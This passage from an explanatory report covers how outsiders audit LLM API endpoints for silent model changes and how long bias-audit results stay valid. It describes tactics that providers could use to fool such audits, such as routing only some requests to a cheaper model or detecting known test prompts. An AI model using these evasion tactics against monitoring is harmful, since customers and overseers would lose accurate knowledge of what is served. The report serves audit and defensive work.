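3. Calculate D = (average matches within the first set) + (average matches within the second set) − 2 × (average matches between the sets).
4. Shuffle the replies into two random sets many times and recalculate D each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a D at least as large as the real one.

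Suppose two replies from the same source match at 12 positions on average, and two from different sources match at 9. Then D is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. If the sources were the same, D would be close to zero.

The test detected lower precision or a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as AI-written) 77.4% of the time in the median case, with a 5% false-alarm rate. It was much worse at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit weights, a difference many hosts consider acceptable.

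In summer 2024 Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints, each of which was one company's service for one of four Meta Llama models. Eleven gave replies that matched neither the 32-bit nor the 16-bit version of the published weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity failed every test, and its sample replies were less varied than the reference model's. Together AI passed every test. The paper discloses that Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI, and it states that no provider saw the results before publication.

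A failed test doesn't prove that a host has replaced the model, because a host that ignores the requested temperature or adds its own system prompt would also change the distribution of outputs.

### Cheap daily checks

Text reveals only which token the model chose. Some APIs also return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to its likeliest tokens, and these can reveal changes too small to affect the text. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x" and ask for one token in return. Their test statistic is

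S = average over tokens of |ā₁ − ā₂|

where ā₁ and ā₂ are a token's average log-probabilities in the earlier and later replies. Averaging is necessary because the values fluctuate slightly from one request to the next. Shuffling the replies gives a p-value, as in the equality test.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs only text, since few APIs return log-probabilities. At a temperature of zero, most short prompts produce the same first token every time. For a few prompts, called border inputs, two tokens are so close to equally likely that rounding determines which one appears. Even a tiny change to the model can widen the gap enough that the same token appears every time.

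Suppose an unchanged model is equally likely to give either of two tokens in reply to each of five border inputs. The chance that three replies to one prompt are all the same is 2 × (1/2)³ = 1/4, and the chance that this happens for all five prompts is (1/4)⁵, or about 0.1%. Fifteen one-token replies can therefore be strong evidence that the model has changed. In practice, the two tokens are often not equally likely, which makes the evidence weaker.

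The table compares the methods on slightly altered copies of small open models. The detection score is the chance that an altered model gets a higher test statistic than an unaltered one, so guessing would score 50%.

| Method | Replies in one test | Detection score | Cost per year | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality test | 10 to each of 25 prompts, up to 50 tokens long | 67% | $146 | Replacing the model for only some requests |
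| Log-probability tracking | 10 to one prompt, one token long | 91.5% | $0.14 | An API that withholds log-probabilities |
| Border inputs | 3 to each of 5 prompts, one token long | 90% | $2.20 | A model without near-ties, or a hidden first token |

All the costs assume the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, but they cover different amounts of testing. The first two cover one reply per prompt each hour, so collecting the replies for one side of a test takes ten hours. The third covers a complete test every hour. The detection scores come from two overlapping sets of altered models, so the small difference between the last two scores means little.

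Chauvin and colleagues tracked the log-probabilities of 189 live endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. All but three affected open models, whose users might expect the most stability. None affected OpenAI's 19 endpoints, which included `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`, the snapshot that Liu later suspected had been silently updated. Regular log-probability readings of that snapshot from May and June 2026 could have tested Liu's suspicion directly.

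The researchers asked four companies about some of the earlier suspected changes. Two didn't reply. The other two, Lambda and Nebius, said they couldn't share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Without confirmation, some of the 37 may be false alarms.

Chauvin and colleagues used the border-input method to monitor 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. In one, Together AI redirected requests for `Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3` to a different model with twice as many parameters. This is the method's one clear confirmation, because the company had listed the change in its public changelog. A developer who never read the changelog would have kept requesting one model and receiving another.

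Each method has gaps in coverage. Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter returned log-probabilities, and only 78% of the 131 endpoints in the later study had at least one border input. A provider can also restrict very short requests, which makes monitoring that relies on them more expensive. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 requests sent through OpenRouter.

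Very sensitive tests also detect changes that may not matter. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that sends 800 short requests every few hours and compares the replies with a baseline. In trials it detected a new model, new serving software or lower precision at the next check, but took 18 checks to detect a temperature change from 0.7 to 0.6. In December 2025 it flagged a live endpoint, and the host, Parasail, confirmed a move to another hardware supplier after a machine failed. An evaluator would still have to rerun the relevant tests to find out whether the move affected users.

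A narrower monitor can show what kind of behaviour has changed. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) track which social issues, out of more than 400, OpenAI and DeepSeek models refuse to discuss. A shift in these refusals suggests a change in content policy, though the shift could come from either the model or a filter.

### Catching a provider that hides a substitution

Outsiders can fairly easily detect a complete swap between very different models. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) cites a tool that distinguishes 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy after eight questions. A provider that wants to save money without getting caught would make a less obvious change.

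Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested several such tactics. When a host ran the advertised model at lower precision, programs trained to recognise a model's writing style did no better than guessing at detecting the change. Asking the model for its name fails too, since a system prompt can make it give a different one. Benchmark scores hardly help either. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on MMLU at full precision and 77.8% at lower precision.

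A provider can also use the cheaper model for only some requests. If it does so for a share ρ, the expected value of D in the equality test becomes

D(ρ) = ρ² × D(1)

because D is a squared distance. With one request in five, D shrinks to 4% of its full size. In Cai and colleagues' experiment, the test then detected the substitution about as often as it raised false alarms. More replies would help, but the cost rises quickly as ρ falls.

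A provider can recognise well-known test prompts and send only those to the advertised model. This tactic works against any audit with predictable questions, including a monitor that sends "x" every hour. Testers can vary the prompts and hide them among ordinary requests. Cai and colleagues conclude that no software method reliably catches a determined provider.

Audits also risk accusing honest providers. *AgentProv* (2026) compares three audit methods on the same nine endpoints. Gao and colleagues' equality test accepted one endpoint as genuine. A second test, which measures how highly a local copy of the model ranks the API's tokens, accepted two. AgentProv's method, which examines a model's choice of tools, accepted seven. Nobody outside the hosts knows what the endpoints were running, so the comparison can't show which method was right. Hidden system prompts are one likely reason for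 the disagreement, because they change a model's wording more than its choice of tools.

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports that its audit flagged 78% of substitutions and only 8% of small temperature changes. But it also flagged 61% of cases in which the same model switched between minimum and high reasoning effort, so an honest change in a default setting could be mistaken for fraud.

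*API-TAIL* (2026) explains that honest hosts choose different temperatures, system prompts and serving software, often without documenting them, so a test against one reference set-up does not distinguish these choices from substitution. Gao and colleagues reduced this problem by accepting a match with either of two precisions. A fuller test would accept every reasonable set-up, but would miss substitutes that behave like one of them.

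### The record an evaluator should publish

An evaluator can't make a provider disclose its changes, but can make the test itself traceable. *How Model Updates Break LLM Reproducibility*, a software developer's guide, recommends saving each request exactly as the software sent it, not just the template. Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard* adds that the scoring method and the choice of API provider can also change a result. A useful record would contain the following:

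| Part of the test | What to record | What a reader can then check |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The identifier requested, the identifier returned, the host and the route | Whether an alias has moved |
| Prompts | The full text sent, including system prompts and retrieved documents | Whether someone has edited the instructions |
| Settings | Temperature, reasoning effort and length limits, including defaults | Whether a default has changed |
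| Harness | Its version, tools, memory rules and computing limits | Whether two agent scores are comparable |
| Runs | The date and time of each request, the number of runs, and any retries | Whether chance or a busy server explains a difference |
| Fallbacks | How many requests another model answered, and which model | How much of the score belongs to the named model |
| Marking | The scoring script, the judge's version and prompt, and the raw replies | Whether the marking has changed |

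Some entries will have to read "unknown". Someone testing a chat app can't see all of its system prompt, and recording the gap is better than letting readers assume there was none. If the raw replies contain private data or secret test questions, the evaluator can keep them for an auditor and publish the rest.

The evaluator could also collect a set of log-probabilities or border-input replies on the day of the test and store them with the results. Anyone who later wants to rely on the score could repeat those requests for a few cents, and a mismatch would be a reason to test again. Even if everything matched, the system could still have changed, since these requests might not trigger a filter or router that affects other questions.

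Existing reporting standards mainly help readers judge whether a test was sound. STREAM, for example, which McCaslin and colleagues proposed in 2025, standardises how developers report tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. Abraham and Bucknall also ask whether readers can connect a report to the deployed system over time. To do that, readers need the returned identifiers, the dates and the fallback counts as much as the description of the test.

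### Why providers withhold details, and possible answers

Some of the secrecy about changes protects users. Providers may change a model or filter because someone has found a way round its safeguards, and attackers could learn from a detailed changelog which weakness to try before the repair reaches every server.

Providers also have trade secrets to protect, and the log-probabilities that make outside monitoring cheap can help a competitor. Researchers have used them to work out hidden details of commercial models, including the size of their internal representations and part of their weights. Cai and colleagues report that several large providers removed or restricted a feature after researchers showed that it could be used to reconstruct the full set of log-probabilities.

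Other reasons mainly serve the provider. Abraham and Bucknall expect providers to resist disclosure rules because these add costs, expose companies to audits and limit their freedom to make changes. Contracts are another obstacle. Cohere had the highest share of applicable points on the scorecard, yet its terms explicitly forbid benchmarking. Five other providers ban using their services to build competing products, and these bans might also cover some evaluations. Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for evaluators who test in good faith and disclose their methods.

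A provider could show that a configuration has changed without revealing what changed. It could calculate a hash of the whole configuration, including the weights, system prompt, filters and routing rules, then sign and date it. The safety report would give the hash of the tested configuration, and each API response would return the current one. If the two differed, the customer would know that the report described another configuration. The provider would need to include a secret random string in the calculation, because otherwise outsiders could test guesses about a short system prompt.

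A signed hash proves what the provider claimed, which helps if a dispute arises later, but the server could still be running something else. Cai and colleagues suggest using a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a processor that protects the software and data inside it from tampering. The hardware can certify which code and weights it has loaded. In a test with a small Llama model and 64 simultaneous requests, this reduced the server's output by 3% and increased the wait for the first token by 16%. Customers would then have to trust the chip maker instead of the provider. The certificate would also have to cover prompts, filters and routing.

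Confidential audits need no new hardware. An auditor could inspect the provider's records and servers, compare them with the configuration in the safety report, and publish only whether they match. This would protect the provider's trade secrets, but the finding would hold only for the day of the visit. Between visits, outsiders could use border inputs or log-probabilities to watch for changes, and the auditor could return if they detect one.

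## When does an evaluation result stop being valid?

An audit's findings describe a configuration only on the day of the test, even if the audit confirms that the provider is running it. Companies and regulators often rely on them for much longer. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) ran the same bias audit three times over 13 months, using 248,400 requests, to see how well its findings held up.

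### The same audit, a year later

Each request gave a language model a pitch for a start-up and a short profile of its founder. The model decided whether to invest and how many euros to offer. Within each comparison, only the founder's name, gender and university changed. Half the profiles named an elite university (Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua), and half named a less prestigious one in the same country (Utah, Sussex or the Harbin Institute of Technology). With 36 names, six universities and 25 repeats, one run of a model took 5,400 requests.

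Facchini tested four models in September 2025, six in September 2026, and six again five weeks later. In all 16 of these runs, founders from elite universities received more money on average. Facchini measures the size of this preference as

d = (average amount for elite founders − average amount for the others) / standard deviation of the amounts

The 16 values of d ranged from 0.17 to 0.88, where 0.2 is conventionally a small effect. Facchini doesn't claim that the preference is unfair, because a degree may carry real information about a founder. The study is about how long the measurement stays accurate.

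Only one of the four original models, a dated snapshot of GPT-4.1, was still available in the same way a year later. Its d had fallen from 0.47 to 0.37, and was 0.38 five weeks after that. The prompts were identical, so their wording can't explain the fall.

It is less certain that GPT-4.1 changed. The fall is statistically significant when the analysis treats every request as independent, but not when it groups requests by founder name. Facchini's main evidence is a p-value of 0.005 from a joint test of nine effects, including preferences related to gender and origin. Such tests can overstate the evidence when there are few groups, and this one used only 36 names.

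Two other models also changed more in five weeks than GPT-4.1 did in a year. d rose by 0.17 for Claude Fable 5.1 and fell by 0.17 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Within a single run, GPT-5.6 Sol's d rose from 0.27 in the first half to 0.42 in the second. GPT-4.1 was much steadier between September and October 2026, but one repeat is too few to measure its run-to-run variation. Facchini also didn't save the model identifiers that the API returned in 2025, so the data can't show whether OpenAI changed the snapshot or the software around it.

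For a fund that has moved to a newer model, the more important comparison is between each older model and its successor. Facchini tested the two OpenAI models on the same day and the other pairs a year apart.

| Older model and successor | d, older | d, successor | Gap in euros, older | Gap in euros, successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.37 | 0.34 | 12,966 | 24,987 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.42 | 0.41 | 32,141 | 21,051 |
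| DeepSeek V3.1, V4 Pro | 0.24 | 0.77 | 31,421 | 75,055 |
| Mistral Large 2411, Large 2512 | 0.23 | 0.51 | 24,084 | 19,691 |

The two measures moved in opposite directions for both companies. Mistral's gap in euros shrank, but its d more than doubled because d divides the gap by the variation in offers, and the newer model's offers varied much less. For OpenAI, d fell slightly while the gap nearly doubled. An auditor therefore has to state which measure a result refers to before anyone can check whether it still holds.

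DeepSeek's preference for elite founders also shifted away from how much money they received and towards whether they received any. The gap in funding rates between elite founders and others grew from 7 percentage points in the older model to 33 in the newer one. The newer model funded elite founders about 91% of the time, up from 62%, while the rate for others hardly changed, at 57% instead of 55%. Among founders who received money, the gap in amounts fell from €30,435 to €9,403, so an auditor who looked only at them would conclude that the bias had shrunk by two thirds. Of the four changes in the elite gap, only DeepSeek's remains significant after correction for multiple tests.

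### Can a bias outlast the evidence for it?

Facchini argues that a whole class of models can share a bias, but an audit result applies only to one model on one date. Models learn from similar data, in which investors have often rewarded elite degrees, so replacing one model with another doesn't remove the preference. It does make the old audit result obsolete, and the provider decides when to replace the model. A fund that uses the provider's model remains responsible for its own decisions, even though it controls neither the model nor how long its audit results stay valid. A fund that runs an open model on its own computers doesn't have this problem, because it decides when the model changes.

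The first two rounds are a weak test of the claim that biases persist. Facchini chose the preference for elite universities partly because every model showed it, and developed the theory after collecting these data. The October round is a better test because Facchini fixed the predicted direction beforehand. Six models each judged six pitches from different industries, and the preference was clear in 33 of the 36 combinations, with all three exceptions coming from GPT-5.6 Sol.

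The size of the effect was much less consistent. For each of the other five models, the effect was 1.6 to 2.7 times as large on the pitch with the strongest preference as on the pitch with the weakest. By comparison, GPT-4.1's effect in 2025 was only about 1.3 times its effect a year later. An audit based on one pitch can therefore give the wrong effect size for another pitch, even if the model has not changed.

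Other preferences in the same data were less durable. GPT-4.1 favoured French names over white American ones in 2025 (d = 0.30), but a year later d was 0.00 and then 0.07. This comparison rests on six names from each group, and the fall isn't significant after correction. Even so, an auditor can't assume that every bias persists just because one does. The study also covers only one task, and Facchini did not check the names with human raters, so it is weak evidence about hiring or lending.

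As one remedy, Facchini proposes running the same audit on every successive model from a provider. On this evidence, the results could support a claim about the direction of a bias, but evaluators would still need to measure its size in each new model.

The other remedy is to make providers keep fixed versions stable, announce changes and identify the model behind each response. Facchini compared what five companies promise with what they did.

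| Company | Stated notice before retiring a generally available model | Notice in the cases studied |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months for GPT-4.1 |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months for Mistral Large 2411 |
| Anthropic | 60 days | No retirement |
| Together AI | 2–3 weeks, or 3 days for redirects | Only a removal date for DeepSeek V3.1 |
| Google | None for stable versions | 3.5 months for Gemini 2.0 Flash |

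OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason in this case. None of the public contracts guarantees a stable model or a notice period for a particular one, though large customers may negotiate better terms. On 8 October 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Facchini had audited the older model on 14 September, so after 24 days the result no longer described the model that answered those requests.

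### Repeating the test every year

A simple way to limit the use of old results is to give them an expiry date. New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* does this for automated tools that screen people for jobs or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year.

NYC DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) explains the calculation. For each sex and ethnic group, the auditor computes

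impact ratio = selection rate for the group / selection rate for the most selected group

In one of the rule's examples, a tool selects 44% of Black applicants and 52% of white applicants, which gives an impact ratio of 0.84.

The rule doesn't shorten an audit's one-year validity when a vendor changes the model inside the tool. If the auditor finishes on 1 January and the vendor switches models on 1 March, the employer can apparently rely on the old audit for another ten months. A large enough change might turn the product into a different tool that needs its own audit, but the rule doesn't define how large the change must be.

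A new audit may also describe the old model. Auditors must use records of the tool's past decisions if enough exist, and NYC DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) confirms that the law sets no specific time period for these records. Suppose a group's impact ratio was 0.95 under the old model and is 0.70 under the new one, while the most selected group's rate hasn't changed. If half the records come from each model, the audit will report a ratio of about 0.83, which is wrong for both.

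New York City's experience is a poor test of whether yearly audits reduce bias, because the city's AI hiring law doesn't require employers to act on the results. The State Comptroller also called the city's enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

Still, a fixed date has advantages. Anyone can check it without the provider's help, and a yearly test can eventually detect unannounced changes. If the auditor uses recent records, the test can also reveal problems caused by a change in who applies.

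### Repeating the test after a change to the system

An event-based rule requires a new test when someone changes the system. The EU AI Act applies such a rule to high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring and credit decisions. These systems need a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which *Article 3* defines as a change after release that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose.

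*Recital 128* of the EU AI Act treats a system as new after certain changes, such as a new operating system or software architecture. The system then needs a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements. Changes that result from the system continuing to learn in use are exempt if the provider specified and assessed them in advance.

These obligations don't apply yet because an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply to systems such as hiring and credit tools from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. In June 2026 the EU's AI Office was still working on guidelines for substantial modification, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026).

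Under this definition, the company that sells a hiring tool must decide whether a change affects compliance, but it may have to repeat the test to find out. If it rents the underlying model, it may not know that the model has changed. Facchini found no notice period in the Act for changes to such a model.

For general-purpose models, the Commission has suggested a threshold based on the computing power used to modify them. Abraham and Bucknall point out that this threshold mainly covers further training. A new system prompt or output filter can change behaviour considerably without using any training compute.

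The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has a broader trigger for updates. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to update a model's safety report when they have reason to think their case for the model's safety no longer holds. Further training, new tools or a serious incident can require an update. So can a better evaluation method, which means a result can stop being valid even if the model hasn't changed. For their most capable models, signatories also promise an update at least every six months, with some exceptions.

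The US Food and Drug Administration can authorise changes to a medical device before the manufacturer makes them. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan, which describes the intended changes, the tests and pass marks for each, and the expected benefits and risks. Once the agency has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application if the device passes the tests. For example, a company might get permission to use images from new scanners to retrain a program that reads X-rays, as long as the program still detects a set share of fractures.

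This approach avoids arguments over what counts as a substantial change, because the parties settle that in advance. It would suit a bank that uses dated snapshots and wants a standing rule for moving to the next one. It works less well if the provider can change the model first and the bank finds out later.

State laws on the most advanced models leave developers more room to decide which changes count. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a transparency report for each new frontier model and each "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Large developers must explain how they decide whether a modification is substantial, so two companies could treat the same change differently. New York amended its RAISE Act in 2026 to follow California's law closely, including on substantially modified models. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

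### Repeating the test when behaviour changes

Abraham and Bucknall want to replace vague terms such as "material change" with three triggers, each with its own consequence.

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large shift on a set of benchmarks, a significant change in refusals on a fixed safety test, or a new dangerous capability | Repeat the full evaluation |
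| Behavioural drift | A shift in replies to a large set of prompts, such as a change in how often they follow a required format | Update the documentation |
| Component | A change to the system prompt, filters, document search, routing, tools, computing budget or tokenizer (the part that splits text into pieces) | Disclose the change within a fixed period |

The first two triggers depend on measured behaviour, while the third is an event-based rule for parts of the system that existing laws often don't cover. In July 2026, for example, Anthropic added a stricter cybersecurity classifier to Fable 5. The component trigger would have required Anthropic to disclose this change, which it did anyway. The drop of roughly 10 points on Mercor's coding benchmark could then have set off the capability trigger, even though the underlying model was apparently the same.

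The proposal's thresholds are only illustrative, and setting them would be difficult. A threshold below normal run-to-run variation would require constant retesting, while a high one would let providers make many small changes without crossing it. If the threshold is 2 points and each of five updates lowers a safety score by 1 point, comparing each version with the last fully evaluated one would trigger a retest, but comparing it with the previous version would not.

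Abraham and Bucknall also warn that providers could tune their systems to the reference questions while behaviour changes elsewhere. They suggest changing the questions regularly or letting qualified outsiders use secret ones, but they expect either measure to reduce the problem, not eliminate it.

Three cases show how differently the rules for repeating a test would work in practice.

| What changes | Yearly test | Test after an announced change | Test after a measured change |
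|---|---|---|---|
| Google redirects a model name | Detects it up to a year late | Detects it if someone reads the changelog | Probably detects it |
| GPT-4.1's preference for elite founders shrinks | Detects it up to a year late, if the test is large enough | Misses it | Detects it only with a large test of that preference |
| A different group of people starts applying | Detects the effect if the records are recent | Misses it | Misses it if the test cases stay the same |

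The second case requires a very large test. Facchini calculates that two runs of 5,400 requests have an 80% chance of detecting a change of 0.10 in d, about as much as GPT-4.1's preference fell. A monitor that sends a few short requests may show that something has changed, but it can't measure a bias this precisely.

### Stating what a result is evidence for

How long a result stays valid depends on the claim it supports. In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) propose giving a result an "evaluation contract" that states the claim and the conditions under which the evidence supports it.

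Companies testing self-driving cars in California have had to report how often the automated driving disengages. A company that tests on easy roads may report few disengagements even if its cars are no safer than a rival's. National crash reports have a similar weakness because they count crashes without the miles driven. A study of Waymo's cars made a fairer comparison by comparing crashes over 7.14 million miles with a benchmark for human drivers. Its conclusion still applies only to the kinds of roads and conditions it covered.

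An evaluation contract would therefore state:

- the ability or risk in question, and the outcome used to measure it
- the number of opportunities for that outcome, such as miles driven or requests answered
- the users and conditions to which the claim applies
- how the data were recorded, and which events might be missing
- who had access to the data, and who chose the comparison.

Lin and colleagues designed the contract for comparisons between deployed systems and haven't tested it in practice. Applied to a changing system, it gives a more precise expiry rule by requiring new evidence for a claim when one of the claim's conditions no longer holds. A contract for a language model would also need to specify the configuration and the date.

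Facchini's first audit could have supported several claims, and they aged very differently.

| Claim based on the September 2025 audit | Evidence from autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| Models favour elite founders on this pitch | Supported in all 12 later runs |
| GPT-4.1 favours elite founders | Supported, with a d of 0.37 and 0.38 |
| GPT-4.1's preference has a d of about 0.47 | Probably out of date |
| GPT-4.1 favours French names over white American ones | No longer supported |
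| DeepSeek's model offers funded elite founders about €30,000 more | Wrong for the successor, at €9,403 |

A regulator deciding whether to investigate AI investment tools could still use the first claim. A fund that wants to correct its offers by a fixed amount needs a current figure for its own model and pitches. The record of what GPT-4.1 did on 14 September 2025 never expires, and the later comparison depends on it.

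### How often is a new test worth its cost?

Testing more often costs money, and testing less often leaves people relying on outdated results. A simple model shows how to balance the two. Let C be the cost of one test, T the number of years between tests, λ the number of important changes per year, and H the yearly cost of the harm from relying on an outdated result. If a change is equally likely at any time between two tests, the old result stays in use for T/2 years on average before the next one. As long as two changes rarely fall between the same two tests, the yearly cost is

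C / T + λ × H × T / 2

and it is lowest when

T = √[2C / (λH)]

Suppose a test of the bank's help desk costs €5,000, one important change happens each year, and relying on outdated results costs €250,000 a year in bad advice and complaints. The best interval between tests is √0.04 = 0.2 years, or about ten weeks, and the total cost is €50,000 a year. Testing only once a year would cost €130,000. The best interval is proportional to the square root of the test's cost, so a test that costs a quarter as much is worth running only twice as often.

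If the provider announced every change in advance, the bank could test each one before adopting it and spend only €5,000 a year. But if the bank relied on announcements alone and the provider made an unannounced change, the bank would keep using the old result until the next announcement, which could easily be a year away.

Combining regular testing with announcements costs less than regular testing alone and is safer than relying on announcements alone. If announcements cover three quarters of the important changes, the regular test only has to catch the remaining quarter. The best interval between tests then doubles to about five months, and the total cost falls to roughly €29,000 a year. A cheap daily monitor could allow an even longer interval by catching some of the unannounced changes.

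H is the hardest number to estimate. It is near zero if the help desk only gives out opening hours, and very large if the help desk decides who gets a loan. The formula applies only if the bank will fix or withdraw a system that fails. If the bank takes no action, as New York's law allows after a bias audit, the new test costs money without preventing any harm.

The bank also needs enough notice to finish the test. If a full evaluation takes a month and the host gives three days' notice of a redirect, the bank must either run an untested model or switch the help desk off. It can avoid that choice by keeping a second configuration tested and ready, or by running an open model itself so that nobody else can replace it.
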